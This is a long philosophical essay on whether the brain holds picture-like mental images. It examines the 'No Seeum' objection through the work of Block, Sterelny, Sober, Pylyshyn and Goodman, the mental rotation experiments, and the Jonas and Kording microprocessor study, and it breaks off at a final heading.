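# Can the Format of a Neural Representation Be Read Off Its Physical Medium? The No Seeum Objection to Pictures in the Brain

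## Format, content and medium in the dispute over mental images

Mental imagery is experience that resembles perception but occurs when the thing in question is not there to perceive. When people away from home want to know how many windows their bedroom has, they usually picture the room and count. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and philosophers have argued about what happens in the brain at such moments, and mainly about whether it contains something like a picture of the bedroom or something more like a description of it. This argument is usually called the imagery debate. One objection to the picture side, which the philosopher Ned Block named the No Seeum objection, is that nobody who looks in a brain sees any pictures there. The strength of that objection depends on how much a thing's physical make-up reveals about the way it represents. Stating this question properly requires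 distinguishing a representation's subject matter, its structure, and the material it is made of.

### One seating plan on paper and in a computer

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* gives the example of George W. Bush sitting to the right of Dick Cheney. A host planning the seating could draw the two men in their seats, write "George W. Bush is sitting to the right of Dick Cheney", or enter the plan in a computer, which might store it as an operator, RIGHT-OF, applied to an ordered pair of names, or as a string of 0s and 1s.

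Content is what a representation says or shows about the world. These all have the same content about the seating, though a drawing will usually show more, such as the gap between the chairs. They differ in format, which is the way a representation is structured to carry its content. In the drawing, the figures of Bush and Cheney are in the same left-to-right order as the men themselves. The names in the sentence don't have to follow that order. The host could instead write "Dick Cheney is sitting to the left of George W. Bush", which reverses the names but describes the same seating.

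The medium is the physical stuff a representation is made of, such as ink, voltages or nerve impulses. The same format can occur in different media. *The Analog-Digital Distinction* (2021) gives the example of a .jpg file, which has the same format whether it is stored on a magnetic floppy disk or an optical CD.

Most physical properties of a medium make no difference to what it represents. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) point out in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* that the printed shapes and colours of a paper map matter, but the type of paper is irrelevant. In a computer, it matters whether a voltage falls in the range for 1 or the range for 0, but not what its exact value is. In a brain, the relevant properties are probably something like the firing rates of neurons, and certainly not their colour or smell. The properties that matter are those to which an interpreter or system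 is sensitive. The reader is the process inside a system that responds to these properties, taking a representation as input and acting on it. It need not be a person or understand anything, so a circuit that fetches a number from memory and adds it to another is a reader.

Readers matter because a state can carry information that nothing in the system uses. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary experiment in which someone looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. One neural response tracks how ripe the apple is and feeds into the decision. Activity also spills over into another area that plays no part in processing ripeness. A scientist recording from that area with an electrode might well be able to tell ripe apples from unripe ones, but the brain does not use the signal there. Pohl and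 colleagues therefore call the second response not functional. They treat functionality as one of four kinds of finding that bear on whether a neural response represents something. The other three are relations between the response and features of the world.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn draws much the same three-way division. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, he calls format "form", and his third level is the realisation of a representation in tissue or hardware. He complains that writers on imagery slide from one level to another. For example, the "size" of a mental image can mean the size of the imagined thing, some property of the code that represents it, or an actual extent of brain tissue. An argument that starts with the first sense and ends with the third confuses the two.

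### What pictorialists and descriptionalists disagree about

Pictorialism is the view that mental images represent as pictures do, and descriptionalism is the view that they represent as language does. Both are claims about format. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor as the most prominent defenders of pictorialism, and Pylyshyn and the philosopher Daniel Dennett as the most prominent defenders of descriptionalism. Block has argued that some objections to pictorialism fail. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, who published an assessment of the debate in 1986, describes Pylyshyn's position as the view that images are "networks of quasi-linguistic representations in a computational workspace" (quoted in *Mental Images*, a set of Lancaster University course notes).

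Fodor fits the list awkwardly, because the 1975 book in which he defends pictorial images is also the one Pylyshyn cites for the "language of thought", the hypothesis that thinking takes place in an inner symbolic code. The two positions are consistent, since someone can hold that most thinking has a language-like format and that images are an exception.

In practice, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a representation counts as descriptional in this debate if it is not pictorial. The RIGHT-OF operator and the string of 0s and 1s would therefore both count, and descriptionalists do not claim that the brain contains English sentences or anything that reads like a description. The category depends on what "pictorial" means. The standard proposal is that a pictorial representation shares at least one visual characteristic, such as shape or colour, with what it represents.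 On this proposal, a black-and-white photograph can depict a pumpkin because it preserves the pumpkin's shape, but a purple triangle cannot because it has no visual characteristic in common with the pumpkin. The encyclopedia acknowledges that a full account of depiction is hard to give, and the difficulty is clear in the case of brains, since nobody has to look at their own neurons to imagine a pumpkin.

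Neither side denies that people have mental images, though the participants have sometimes obscured this. Dennett, for example, once described the debate as a war between believers and sceptics, and wrote of "abandoning" images. But Pylyshyn explicitly accepts that people experience imagery, and says there is little disagreement about what the experience is like. He wants to know what causes it.

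Part of the trouble is that the term "mental imagery" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* identifies three uses in the literature. The term can refer to the experience, to picture-like representations that supposedly give rise to the experience, or to whatever representations give rise to it, picture-like or not. The title of Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis's 2006 book, *The Case for Mental Imagery*, could therefore refer to a defense of the experience, which almost everybody accepts, or of pictorialism, which the book does defend. A few theorists deny that inner representations cause imagery at all, but both sides of the dispute over format assume that they do.

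### The box with a rabbit on it

The most natural argument for pictorialism is from introspection. When people attend to their image of a rabbit, it seems to look like a rabbit. Pictures, unlike descriptions, look like what they represent, so the image must be a picture.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Suppose someone finds a closed box with a crude black-and-white image of a rabbit in a meadow on its surface. A slide projector inside the box might be projecting the image, in which case the process behind it is pictorial. Or a computer inside might be running through a string of 0s and 1s that turns some points on the surface black and others grey, in which case, according to the encyclopedia, the process is not pictorial. The surface looks the same either way, so examining it cannot show which process produced the image.

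In the analogy, the surface stands for the experience of imagery and the machinery for the representation underneath. Pictorialists think the machinery resembles what shows on the surface, and descriptionalists disagree. Introspection reaches only the surface, so it cannot support either view. The analogy is imperfect, because the box has a picture on its outside, whereas an experience of a rabbit need not be a picture of anything. It also assumes that a string of digits listing the shade of every point is not a kind of picture, which a pictorialist could dispute. But neither flaw helps the argument from introspection, because the look of the experience still gives no reason to think that the hidden representation shares that look.

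Block shows that the same argument proves too much. His example, as Lancaster University reports it, is a mental image of the Grand Canal in Venice. The introspector concludes that the image is a picture because having it is like looking at a photograph of the canal. But having the image is also like seeing the canal itself, and nobody concludes that the image is a canal, so similar experiences need not involve similar things.

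There is decent evidence that imagining and seeing are closely related, which may seem to support pictorialism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1910 study in which Perky asked people to imagine objects, such as a banana, on a screen in front of them. She then projected a very faint banana onto the screen and slowly brightened it until any newcomer to the room could see it. The subjects never realised that they were looking at a real image. Similarly, Bisiach and Luzzatti (1978) found that patients with brain damage who ignored everything in one half of their visual field also ignored the same half of what they imagined.

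All this supports the claim that imagery shares mechanisms with perception. Block calls this claim "Overlap" in *Assignment 7*, a sheet of essay questions for his philosophy of mind students, and asks them to explain how it differs from pictorialism. Overlap does not establish pictorialism, because nobody has shown that seeing itself depends on inner pictures. If the representations behind vision are descriptional and imagery uses them, then imagery is descriptional too, however much it feels like seeing.

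Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, adds a reason to distrust introspection about format. People looking at a real scene have a strong impression of taking in a detailed panorama, but when experimenters alternate two versions of a picture, viewers find it extremely hard to spot even a large difference near the middle. Their impression of detail misleads them about how much information they have stored. Pylyshyn sees no reason to expect introspection to be more reliable for imagery. He argues that people know through introspection what they are thinking about and mistake this for knowledge of the format they are thinking in.

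### Mental rotation

If introspection cannot settle the format of mental images, perhaps the time people take to use them can. Shepard and Metzler (1971) made this idea famous with *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, published in *Science* in February of that year. They showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each, over eight to ten one-hour sessions. Each drawing showed an unfamiliar object made of ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled elbows. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, in orientations that differed by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. In the other half, one object was a rotated mirror image of the other. Subjects pulled a right-hand lever for "same" and a left-hand lever for "different", as fast as they could without making mistakes. The mirror images were meant to stop them from answering from one telltale feature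 without comparing the whole shapes.

The "same" pairs came in two kinds. In some, the second drawing was a copy of the first, turned in the plane of the page like the hand of a clock. In others, the second drawing showed the object turned about a vertical axis, so the lines on the page changed in length and angle as well as position.

At 0° the subjects took about 1 second to pull the correct lever. At 180° they took between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the subject, and the times rose in a straight line between the two. Shepard and Metzler analysed each subject's times separately for each kind of rotation, and all 16 sets had a highly significant linear trend with no significant curvature. They put the average speed at roughly 60° per second, though someone who needed 6 seconds at 180° must have been nearer 36°. Only 3.2 percent of responses were wrong. Knowing the axis and direction of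 the turn in advance cut the times by no more than 20 percent, so Shepard and Metzler tentatively concluded that most of each response time went on the rotation itself and little on preparing for it. The subjects all said afterwards that they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could not make it turn faster than a certain rate.

Pictorialists liked this result because times that grow steadily with the angle are what one would expect if people turn an inner stand-in for the object through all the positions in between. A system that stored each orientation as a number could instead find the difference by subtraction, which takes no longer when the answer is 180 than when it is 20. Still, a descriptional system could produce the same steady increase by updating a list of coordinates a few degrees at a time. One finding is also a problem for the view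 that the inner picture is flat. Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation in the plane of the paper, although it changes a drawing in a far more complicated way, so whatever the subjects were turning behaved like a solid object.

Other psychologists doubted that subjects were rotating anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task and found that they glanced back and forth between the drawings more often when the angle was larger, which alone might account for the extra time. Others suggested that subjects compared the objects piece by piece, or pointed out that nobody had told them to use imagery.

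To address the problem of eye movements, Cooper and Shepard (1973) showed people a single tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. Even with no second drawing to glance at, people took longer the further the letter was from upright, though the relationship was less linear. Later experiments found the effect in people blind from birth, who presumably rotate something they know by touch or movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that mental rotation is real and robust, which seems right, but the results with blind people mean that the effect alone does not prove that the representation is specifically visual.

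Kosslyn went on to time people as they shifted attention across their images, and he counted such findings as evidence for what he called quasi-pictures. Pylyshyn thinks that in most of these experiments people are simulating what they believe they would see if the event really happened, so the timing reflects their beliefs about the world. He proposes what he calls a null hypothesis, that thinking with images uses the same format as any other thinking and differs only in being about how things look. He recommends holding this view until somebody produces evidence against it, though he admits in the same article that he does not believe it in his "heart of hearts". He expects that images are special in some way, but thinks nobody has yet managed to say how.

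## The No Seeum objection, and why sentences seem to escape it

The evidence so far consists of what people say about their mental images and how long they take to use them. The No Seeum objection doesn't depend on either. When people look in a brain they see no pictures, so according to the objection there aren't any.

The objection rests on the difficulty of saying where an inner picture could be, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma for pictorialists. If mental pictures are non-physical, they are the wrong sort of thing for a science of the mind. If they are physical, they must be somewhere in the brain, and it is not clear that anything there could count as a picture. According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers and cognitive scientists became descriptionalists largely because of such worries. Block, however, calls objections of this kind "flat-footed",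 according to *Representations and Imagery II*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on his paper and Sterelny's.

Even so, the objection is a valid argument when someone writes it out in full:

1. If pictorialism is true, a person who has a mental image has a picture in the mind.
2. Whatever is in the mind is in the brain.
3. If there were pictures in the brain, an inspector who looked there would see them.
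4. Inspectors have looked, and they have seen none.
5. Therefore there are no pictures in the brain, and pictorialism is false.

Lancaster University's short version of the objection is that if you open up the skull, you don't see any images. This is the fourth line of the argument. The third line usually goes unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because people can look in the right place and still fail to notice what is there.

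Few people in this debate would deny that the mind is in the brain, and a surgeon who opens the skull sees folds and blood vessels but no pictures. The objection's opening line is more questionable. The philosopher Alan Lacey says in *Iff Illocutions* that pictorialists agree there is no actual picture in the brain. On his account, they think that someone who imagines a red tomato represents something as a red tomato, and that the representing is spatial rather than linguistic. If a "picture" is something people would recognise as a picture on sight, these pictorialists don't believe in inner pictures, and the objection doesn't apply to them. If it is anything that represents in the way pictures do, they do believe in inner pictures, but then somebody has to show that an inspector would notice one. The objection needs a single sense of "picture" in which pictorialists believe in inner pictures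 and an inspector would notice them, and such a sense is hard to find.

### What an inspector could miss

An inspector could easily miss many ordinary pictures. A drawing in lemon juice is invisible until someone heats the paper. A photograph shrunk to the size of a full stop looks like a full stop to the naked eye. The picture on a television is there only while the set is on, so a repairer who takes the set apart will not find it.

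A picture in a brain could be hard to see for all of these reasons. Neurons are microscopic, and they signal by electrical and chemical changes that we can't see with the naked eye. A mental image also lasts only while someone is imagining something, so no dissected brain would contain one, and neither would most brains exposed during surgery.

A defender of the objection can give the inspector a complete record of what every neuron does while someone pictures her bedroom. This would make a picture harder to miss, but it would not guarantee that the inspector noticed it. In *Consciousness, Big Science, and Conceptual Clarity*, Block argues that proposed maps of every neuron's activity would be far from sufficient for explaining how the mind works, and that researchers also need to develop concepts that connect neural activity to psychology. He is writing about neuroscience in general, but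 the point also applies to images, because an inspector with a complete record still has to know what would count as a picture in it.

### How much an empty search proves

The strength of the objection depends on how likely an inspector is to miss real pictures. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the brain contains pictures and that it doesn't. Suppose also that the inspector never mistakes something else for a picture, so he is certain to see none if there are none. If there are pictures, he misses them with probability *m*. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing none if there are pictures, divided by the chance of seeing none if there aren't, which here is *m* / 1, or *m*. An empty search therefore multiplies the odds in favour of pictures by *m*, and the probability that there are pictures becomes *m* / (1 + *m*).

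| Chance of missing real pictures (invented) | Probability of pictures before the search | Probability of pictures after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 50% | about 5% |
| 50% | 50% | about 33% |
| 95% | 50% | about 49% |

Finding no pictures in the brain shows that there are none if the inspector could not have missed them. But if he would miss them 95 percent of the time, finding none lowers the probability that they are there by only about one percentage point.

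Repeating the search adds evidence when the inspectors' chances of missing the pictures are independent. If twenty inspectors each had a 95 percent chance of missing the pictures and none of them saw any, the probability of pictures would fall to about 26 percent. With a hundred such inspectors, it would fall below 1 percent. But the chances are not independent if everyone misses the pictures for the same reason. If a hundred people look with the naked eye for signals it cannot register, the last ninety-nine searches add no evidence.

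The right value of *m* also depends on what kind of picture a pictorialist believes in. If the picture is a patch of tissue coloured like a postcard, *m* is close to zero and finding nothing refutes the view, but Lacey's pictorialists do not hold it. For anyone without instruments, *m* is close to 1 when the picture is a pattern of electrical activity, so failing to see one is almost no evidence against it.

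The starting odds also don't have to be even. Elliott Sober (1976), in *Mental Representations*, points out that psychologists can posit mental pictures to explain behaviour, without relying on introspection. A theory that includes pictures then gains support if it correctly predicts how people respond to different stimuli. Such evidence could shift the odds a long way before anyone examines a brain. Sober did not think psychologists should posit mental pictures yet. *Ordinary Pictures, Mental Representations, and Logical Forms*, a response to his paper, suggests that his reasons may need re-examining, because he characterises pictures less adequately than he supposes.

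### The image is blue and the brain is not

Another argument is easy to confuse with the No Seeum objection because both rely on what brains look like. In Lancaster University's version, a mental image can be brilliant blue, but no part of the brain is. By Leibniz's Law, identical things have all their properties in common, so the blue image is not a part of the brain.

Here the inspector only has to establish that no part of the brain is brilliant blue, which is much easier than recognising a picture. But the argument proves more than a descriptionalist wants. Its conclusion is that the image is not any part of the brain, whether a picture or a description. Someone who thinks that images are networks of symbols in the brain would have to give up that view too, since the symbols aren't blue either.

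The claim that the image is blue confuses the experience with the representation underneath it. When people picture a clear sky, they have an experience of something blue. It doesn't follow that the representation is blue, any more than the word "blue" has to be in blue ink. Lacey likewise points out that imagining a tomato does not involve a circular bit of the brain being red. Pylyshyn's complaint about the "size" of mental images also applies to their colour.

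Physicalists who think the experience is a brain process can give much the same answer. They can say that imagining blue is a process in which someone has blue in mind, and that the process need not have a colour.

The objection still poses a problem for pictorialists. A colour photograph of the sky is generally blue, while the word "blue" doesn't have to be. If mental images represent as pictures do, one might expect them to have at least some of the features they show. Pictorialists can easily give up colour, because a black-and-white photograph is still a picture. But Lacey's pictorialists don't require a round piece of brain for a round tomato either, and anyone who gives up both colour and shape has to explain what still makes the representation pictorial.

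### The missing viewer

Opponents of pictorialism add that the brain lacks the equipment for using pictures. The Lancaster University course notes mention an "eye" to look at the images and an apparatus to rotate them, which the mental rotation experiments would seem to require. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Paraphernalia Objection and quotes Dennett's analogy of a fool who puts a television camera on his car and connects it to a small receiver under the bonnet so that the engine can see where it is going. The receiver shows an image, but there is nothing under the bonnet to watch it.

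This is a better argument than the No Seeum objection, because a picture that nothing in the system used would not be a representation in the relevant sense. But a system can use a picture without a second pair of eyes. Sober gives the example of dividing a picture into a grid of squares and counting the red ones, which a fairly primitive machine can do. A little man in the head explains nothing if he has all the abilities of the person he is supposed to explain, but he may explain something if all he can do is count red squares. The problem with Dennett's car is that no part of the engine responds to the receiver. Cars that brake automatically when a camera detects a pedestrian do have parts that respond to the camera, and none of those parts needs all the abilities of a driver.

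A sentence in the brain, like a picture, would do nothing unless some process responded to it. If the absence of any obvious reading equipment is evidence against pictures, it is equally evidence against sentences.

### Sentences on punched cards

Nobody who opens a skull sees sentences either, so one would expect the objection to trouble descriptionalists as much as it troubles their opponents. But descriptionalists seem to have an easy answer. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Sterelny observes that sentences can take the form of sound waves, marks on paper, electrical pulses or punched cards, and asks, "Why not then as patterns of neural firings as well?"

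He relies on medium independence, the ability of one kind of representation to occur in many different physical media. Someone can say the sentence "The canal is wide", print it, tap it out in Morse code or punch it into a card. The taps and the card look nothing alike, but they are versions of the same sentence because each has parts that a reader with the right code can tell apart, and because those parts come in the right order. Almost anything that can be in a few distinguishable states can carry a sentence, including neurons, which can fire or stay silent.

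An inspector should therefore not expect to recognise sentences in the brain. Without knowing the brain's code, if it has one, he would see only cells firing, just as someone who doesn't know Morse code hears only clicks. He would almost always miss real sentences, so *m* is almost 1, and seeing none hardly changes the probability that they are there.

Descriptionalists gain very little from this. Sterelny's question suggests that neural sentences are possible and that nobody should expect to see them, but it gives no reason to think they exist. Descriptionalists also escape the objection easily because descriptionalism in this debate covers more or less any non-pictorial format, and so implies almost nothing about how a brain should look. Even if an inspector would spot real pictures one time in twenty and would never spot real sentences, an empty search would favour sentences over pictures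 by only 20 to 19.

### Whether pictures need a visible medium

Pictorialists can borrow Sterelny's answer only if pictures are as independent of their medium as sentences are, and there is a decent case that they are not. On the standard proposal, a picture must share at least one visible feature with its object. Visible features such as colour and shape belong to the physical thing that does the depicting. A painter can show the Grand Canal in oil, chalk or coloured sand, because these materials have colours and can be arranged in shapes, but not in sound waves, which don't look like anything. Nerve impulses seem unable to depict the canal for the same reason.

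People send pictures down wires all the time, but what travels down the wire may be a description rather than a picture. The Lancaster University lecture notes describe a rectangle in words: a straight line runs from A to B, lines of equal length drop vertically from both points, and a fourth line joins their ends. According to the notes, sophisticated computer graphics work this way, using a long list of instructions about which lines to draw. Whoever receives the list can draw the picture from it, but the list itself is a description. A sentence in Morse code, however, is already a sentence before anyone writes it out in letters. If pictures lose their format in transmission and sentences keep theirs, then Sterelny's answer works only for sentences.

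This is probably the best case for treating the two differently, but it relies heavily on the idea of a shared visible feature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the word "apple" written in red ink does not depict an apple, so sharing a visible feature is not enough to make something a picture. That does not damage the argument by itself, because the argument only requires that pictures share such a feature. A bigger problem is that nobody has a clear definition of "visible feature". The encyclopedia merely supposes that someone could give one without begging the question, and relies on uncontroversial examples such as colour and shape.

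A shape can also be present where nobody can see it. The drum of a photocopier carries a pattern of electric charge in the shape of the original document, which stays invisible until toner sticks to it. If the original is a photograph of the Grand Canal, the charge has the same layout as the photograph, with the bridge above the water. It is hard to say why this pattern would become a picture only when the toner sticks. So being electrical and invisible does not stop something from being a picture, as long as its parts keep their arrangement.

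Other accounts of what makes a representation pictorial don't mention visibility. The Lancaster University lecture notes describe one in which images are pictorial if the brain uses them as people use maps and pictures, and another in which closeness in the representation must stand for closeness in the world. They also discuss the idea that images are analogue. This could mean that every difference in the representation marks a difference in the object, as with the position of a blip on a radar screen. It could also mean that the link between the two is not a convention, as with the mercury in a thermometer. A voltage can track temperature as well as mercury does, so if being analogue were enough to make a representation pictorial, nerve impulses could form pictures. It probably isn't enough, since a thermometer is analogue but doesn't picture the temperature.

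Many pictorialists want something closer to a real picture. The philosopher Sam Clarke, in *Mapping the Mental Image*, describes a fairly literal view, on which an image depicts a scene by having spatially arranged parts that picture parts of the scene. The view also holds that an image shows several properties at once, just as a realistic painting can hardly show an object's colour without showing its shape. Clarke thinks this second claim conflicts with what psychologists know about early vision, which literalists expect to share a format with imagery. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) briefly showed people coloured letters, such as a blue T, a green X and a red O, while keeping the viewers from attending directly to the shapes. People regularly reported wrong combinations, such as a blue O. They were significantly less likely to report colours or letters that had not appeared, so they seem to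 have registered the right features and combined them wrongly. This is puzzling if the visual system records shape and colour together, as a photograph does.

Clarke suggests that images are more like maps. A map can mark a pond with the word "POND", which looks nothing like a pond, and still show where the pond is. The brain might have one map of where the colours are and another of where the edges are. If so, an inspector who looks for a tiny blue canal is looking for the wrong thing, even though the representation is spatial. In Clarke's maps, spatial relations between the parts must still stand for spatial relations between the things they represent, which is not required of sentences.

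Sterelny does not see this difference as refuting pictorialism. In *The Imagery Debate* (1986) he argues that depictive neural representation, in which neurons represent as pictures do, is intelligible in principle, although he criticises Kosslyn's version of the idea. Block goes further and offers pictorialists the same defence that descriptionalists have, because he thinks the kind of representation something is depends largely on the system it belongs to.

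## Block's reply: the kind of representation depends on the system

Three years before Sterelny's remark about punched cards, Block had argued that the same kind of defence works for pictures. He did so in a 1983 paper called "Mental Pictures and Cognitive Science". His argument relies on the idea of a representational system, meaning the rules and processes by which something produces, reads and uses physical states as representations. The version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes to this:

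1. People can recognise a description as a description only if they know the representational system it belongs to.
2. The same goes for pictures, because what makes something a picture or a description depends in large part on the system in which it functions.
3. Nobody yet knows much about the brain's representational system.
4. So anyone who looks at a brain is unlikely to be able to tell which structures are representations, let alone which of them are pictures.

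Descriptionalists should accept the first line, since they use it to explain why nobody sees sentences in the brain. The second line is the most important, but it isn't quite enough to establish the conclusion. Whether a metal disc is a coin depends on a monetary system, for example, yet travellers recognise foreign coins on sight because coins everywhere look much alike. Block must also assume that pictures in the brain, if there are any, don't look much like familiar pictures. This is a safe assumption, because neurons have so little in common with paint.

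### Eight bytes and their readers

Computers store everything as bits, so they make it easy to see how one physical state can belong to different systems. Take these eight bytes, in hexadecimal notation, where each digit stands for four bits:

42 42 42 7E 7E 42 42 42

In bits, 42 is 01000010 and 7E is 01111110. The table shows what three readers would do with these bytes: a display that puts each byte on its own row and lights a cell for every 1, a printer that uses ASCII (the standard code for text), and a routine that adds numbers.

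| Byte | Display (# is a lit cell) | Printer | Adding routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | `.#....#.` | B | 66 |
| 42 | `.#....#.` | B | 66 |
| 42 | `.#....#.` | B | 66 |
| 7E | `.######.` | ~ | 126 |
| 7E | `.######.` | ~ | 126 |
| 42 | `.#....#.` | B | 66 |
| 42 | `.#....#.` | B | 66 |
| 42 | `.#....#.` | B | 66 |

From the same 64 voltages in memory, the display shows a capital H, the printer prints BBB~~BBB, and the adding routine returns 648. An engineer who measured every voltage perfectly would still not know whether the memory held a picture, text or a list of numbers. To find out, she would have to trace which part of the machine fetches the bytes and what it does with them.

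The reader can also change the content while the format stays the same. Some dot-matrix printers treat each byte as a column of dots instead of a row. Such a printer would turn the same bytes into an H lying on its side, which looks like a capital I.

The format of a representation depends on the readers a system actually has. If a memory is wired only to the adding routine, its bytes are numbers, even though they would show an H if somebody plugged in a display. So pictorialism is not trivially true just because someone could invent a reader for which a given brain state is a picture of the Grand Canal.

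The medium also limits what a reader can do, so an inspector can rule some things out just by examining it. Sober argues that a mind can be no more complex than the physical system it runs on, so nothing as uniform as a bowl of jelly could have a human mind. Similarly, eight bytes have about 18 billion billion possible states, one for every black-and-white pattern on an eight-by-eight grid. A single byte has only 256, so no reader could use one byte to tell all those patterns apart.

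A programmer can also sometimes make a good guess about what a file contains. If every fifth or sixth byte in a long file is 20, the ASCII code for a space, the file probably contains English text. But she can guess this only because she already knows ASCII, and nobody has a comparable list of codes for the brain.

### Goodman's electrocardiogram and Sober's canvas

Before Block's paper, the philosopher Nelson Goodman had argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that whether something is a picture depends on the symbol system it belongs to. He compared an electrocardiogram, the line a machine traces to record a heartbeat, with a drawing of Mount Fuji by Hokusai. The two black lines could be exactly alike. A doctor reading the electrocardiogram only needs to know how high the line is at each point and can ignore its thickness and colour, but in the drawing those matter too. So someone who can see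 the ink but doesn't know how people use the line can't tell whether it is a picture or a graph.

Sober cites Goodman for another difference, that languages have notational systems and pictures don't. A notational system is, roughly, a set of separate characters like an alphabet, in which small differences between two copies of a letter don't count. Sober doesn't think this separates all pictures from language. A black-and-white newspaper photograph uses a limited number of greys, and slight differences between patches caused by the paper or the ink mean nothing. The photograph is digital because such differences don't count in the system, although the ink may vary continuously.

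Sober also anticipated much of Block's reply. He says that the physical properties that matter in familiar pictures are accidental, and that other properties could serve the same functions. Psychologists who posit mental pictures therefore don't have to suppose that the brain contains "little canvases and newspaper columns". He also imagines someone stipulating that a plain red canvas represents the Empire State Building. The canvas might then function more like a word than a picture. An inspector could therefore miss pictures that don't look like pictures, or count something as a picture when the system uses it in some other way.

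Someone can accept that format depends on the system and still side with the descriptionalists, as Sober does. He thinks the brain is digital, and that a digital pictorial system is really a language with limited powers. Such a system can represent that there is a tree and a meadow, but it has no general way to express "not" or "or". He therefore holds that if thinking does use pictures, it uses an impoverished language.

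Schwartz (1981), in *Imagery*, also cites *Languages of Art*. He says that some critics of imagery research think explaining cognition with images is misguided in principle. If the No Seeum objection worked, it would justify their view without any experiments.

### A games console with every transistor on record

Block's conclusion suggests that people could have a complete physical record of an unfamiliar system and still be unable to say how it represents anything. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something close to this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They took the MOS 6502, a chip that powered the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, an Atari games console. They studied it as if it were a brain, to see whether popular neuroscience methods would reveal how it processes information.

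They could do this because the Visual6502 team had already stripped a chip of its casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording recorded this data while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

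In one analysis they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neurologists draw conclusions from brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. The other 385 mattered to only one or two of the games. Disabling some of these stopped only Donkey Kong. The transistors perform simple functions, such as adding, that aren't specific to Donkey Kong, but a careless researcher might conclude from this result that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

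The result most relevant to representation concerns brightness. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a "spike", like a neuron firing, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to certain brightnesses. Neuroscientists often use such patterns to work out what a neuron represents. But none of the five transistors shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the next pixel's brightness. Their apparent sensitivity to brightness probably came from differences between stages of the game.

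Other methods produced a mixture of truths and errors:

- An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip physically has only one type.
- Average activity in different regions had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but on this chip they are by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal's future, correctly showed that the chip's registers affect its accumulator (both are small stores for numbers in use). In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
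- A method that summarised all the activity in six patterns found some that matched the chip's clock and one that matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but knowing about them reveals little about how the chip processes information.

What the analyses missed is the account that students of electrical engineering learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on the numbers in its registers, and fetches the next one. Without this account, an analyst couldn't say whether a byte passing through the chip was an instruction, a number or one row of a picture. (As an instruction, 42 makes this particular chip freeze until someone resets it.)

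Jonas and Kording were not looking for pictures, so their study supports only the general point that someone can have complete data about a medium and still not know how to interpret them. They also warn against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain, and they expect some of their methods would have worked better if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The photographs of the chip were useful, since they provided a wiring diagram good enough for a working copy that ran the games, but making the copy did not reveal what the chip's signals stand for.

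### Stored pictures and displayed pictures

One objection to Block is that the eight bytes only encoded a picture, which didn't exist until the display lit up. For example, the Atari console had only 128 bytes of working memory, too little to store a whole screen, so its programs supplied the picture one line at a time, and the complete scene appeared only on the television. If the objection is right, Block has shown that an inspector could miss a code for pictures in the brain, but a descriptionalist can accept such codes. A pictorialist would still have to find something in the brain that plays the role of the screen.

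Some pictorialists have invited this demand. Kosslyn, in *Demystifying imagery*, says his group began with the idea that visual images might be like the displays a computer program produces on a cathode ray tube. In that comparison, the image corresponds to the display, and the file from which the display is generated may have some other format.

However, only a human reader needs a screen. Suppose a program needs to check whether the lit cells form a single connected shape. It can start at one lit cell and check the bits immediately before and after it, which are its left and right neighbours, and the bits eight places before and after it, which are the cells above and below. If it repeats this for every lit cell it reaches, and accounts for the ends of rows, it will find that the H is connected. The program displays nothing, but it treats the bits as a grid in which each bit stands for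 one place.

The objection is more convincing for other files. The H could also be stored like this:

03 42 02 7E 03 42

This means three rows of 42, two rows of 7E and three more rows of 42. It takes six bytes instead of eight and describes the same H. But the program that checks for connected shapes would fail on it, because the bit eight places back is no longer the cell above. The byte 03 also doesn't stand for any part of the H, since it only gives the number of times to repeat a row. Another process has to unpack the file first, so it is fair to say that these six bytes encode a picture but are not a picture themselves.

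Even then, the unpacking can produce eight more bytes of memory. So if this is the right way to distinguish a picture from a code for one, the difference depends on whether the system uses the parts of the state to stand for parts of the scene or has to convert them into something else first. It doesn't depend on whether anything lights up. For a pictorialist, this means the brain may not need a screen, but it does need processes that use the parts of some of its states to stand for parts of a scene without converting them first.

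Objectors could insist that a real picture of an H must contain something H-shaped, and no part of the memory has to be H-shaped. That demand is reasonable if pictures must share a visible feature with what they show, but it is harder to justify if what matters is how the system uses the bits. The view that images are spatial only in function is based on this second idea.

### Doing without an inner eye

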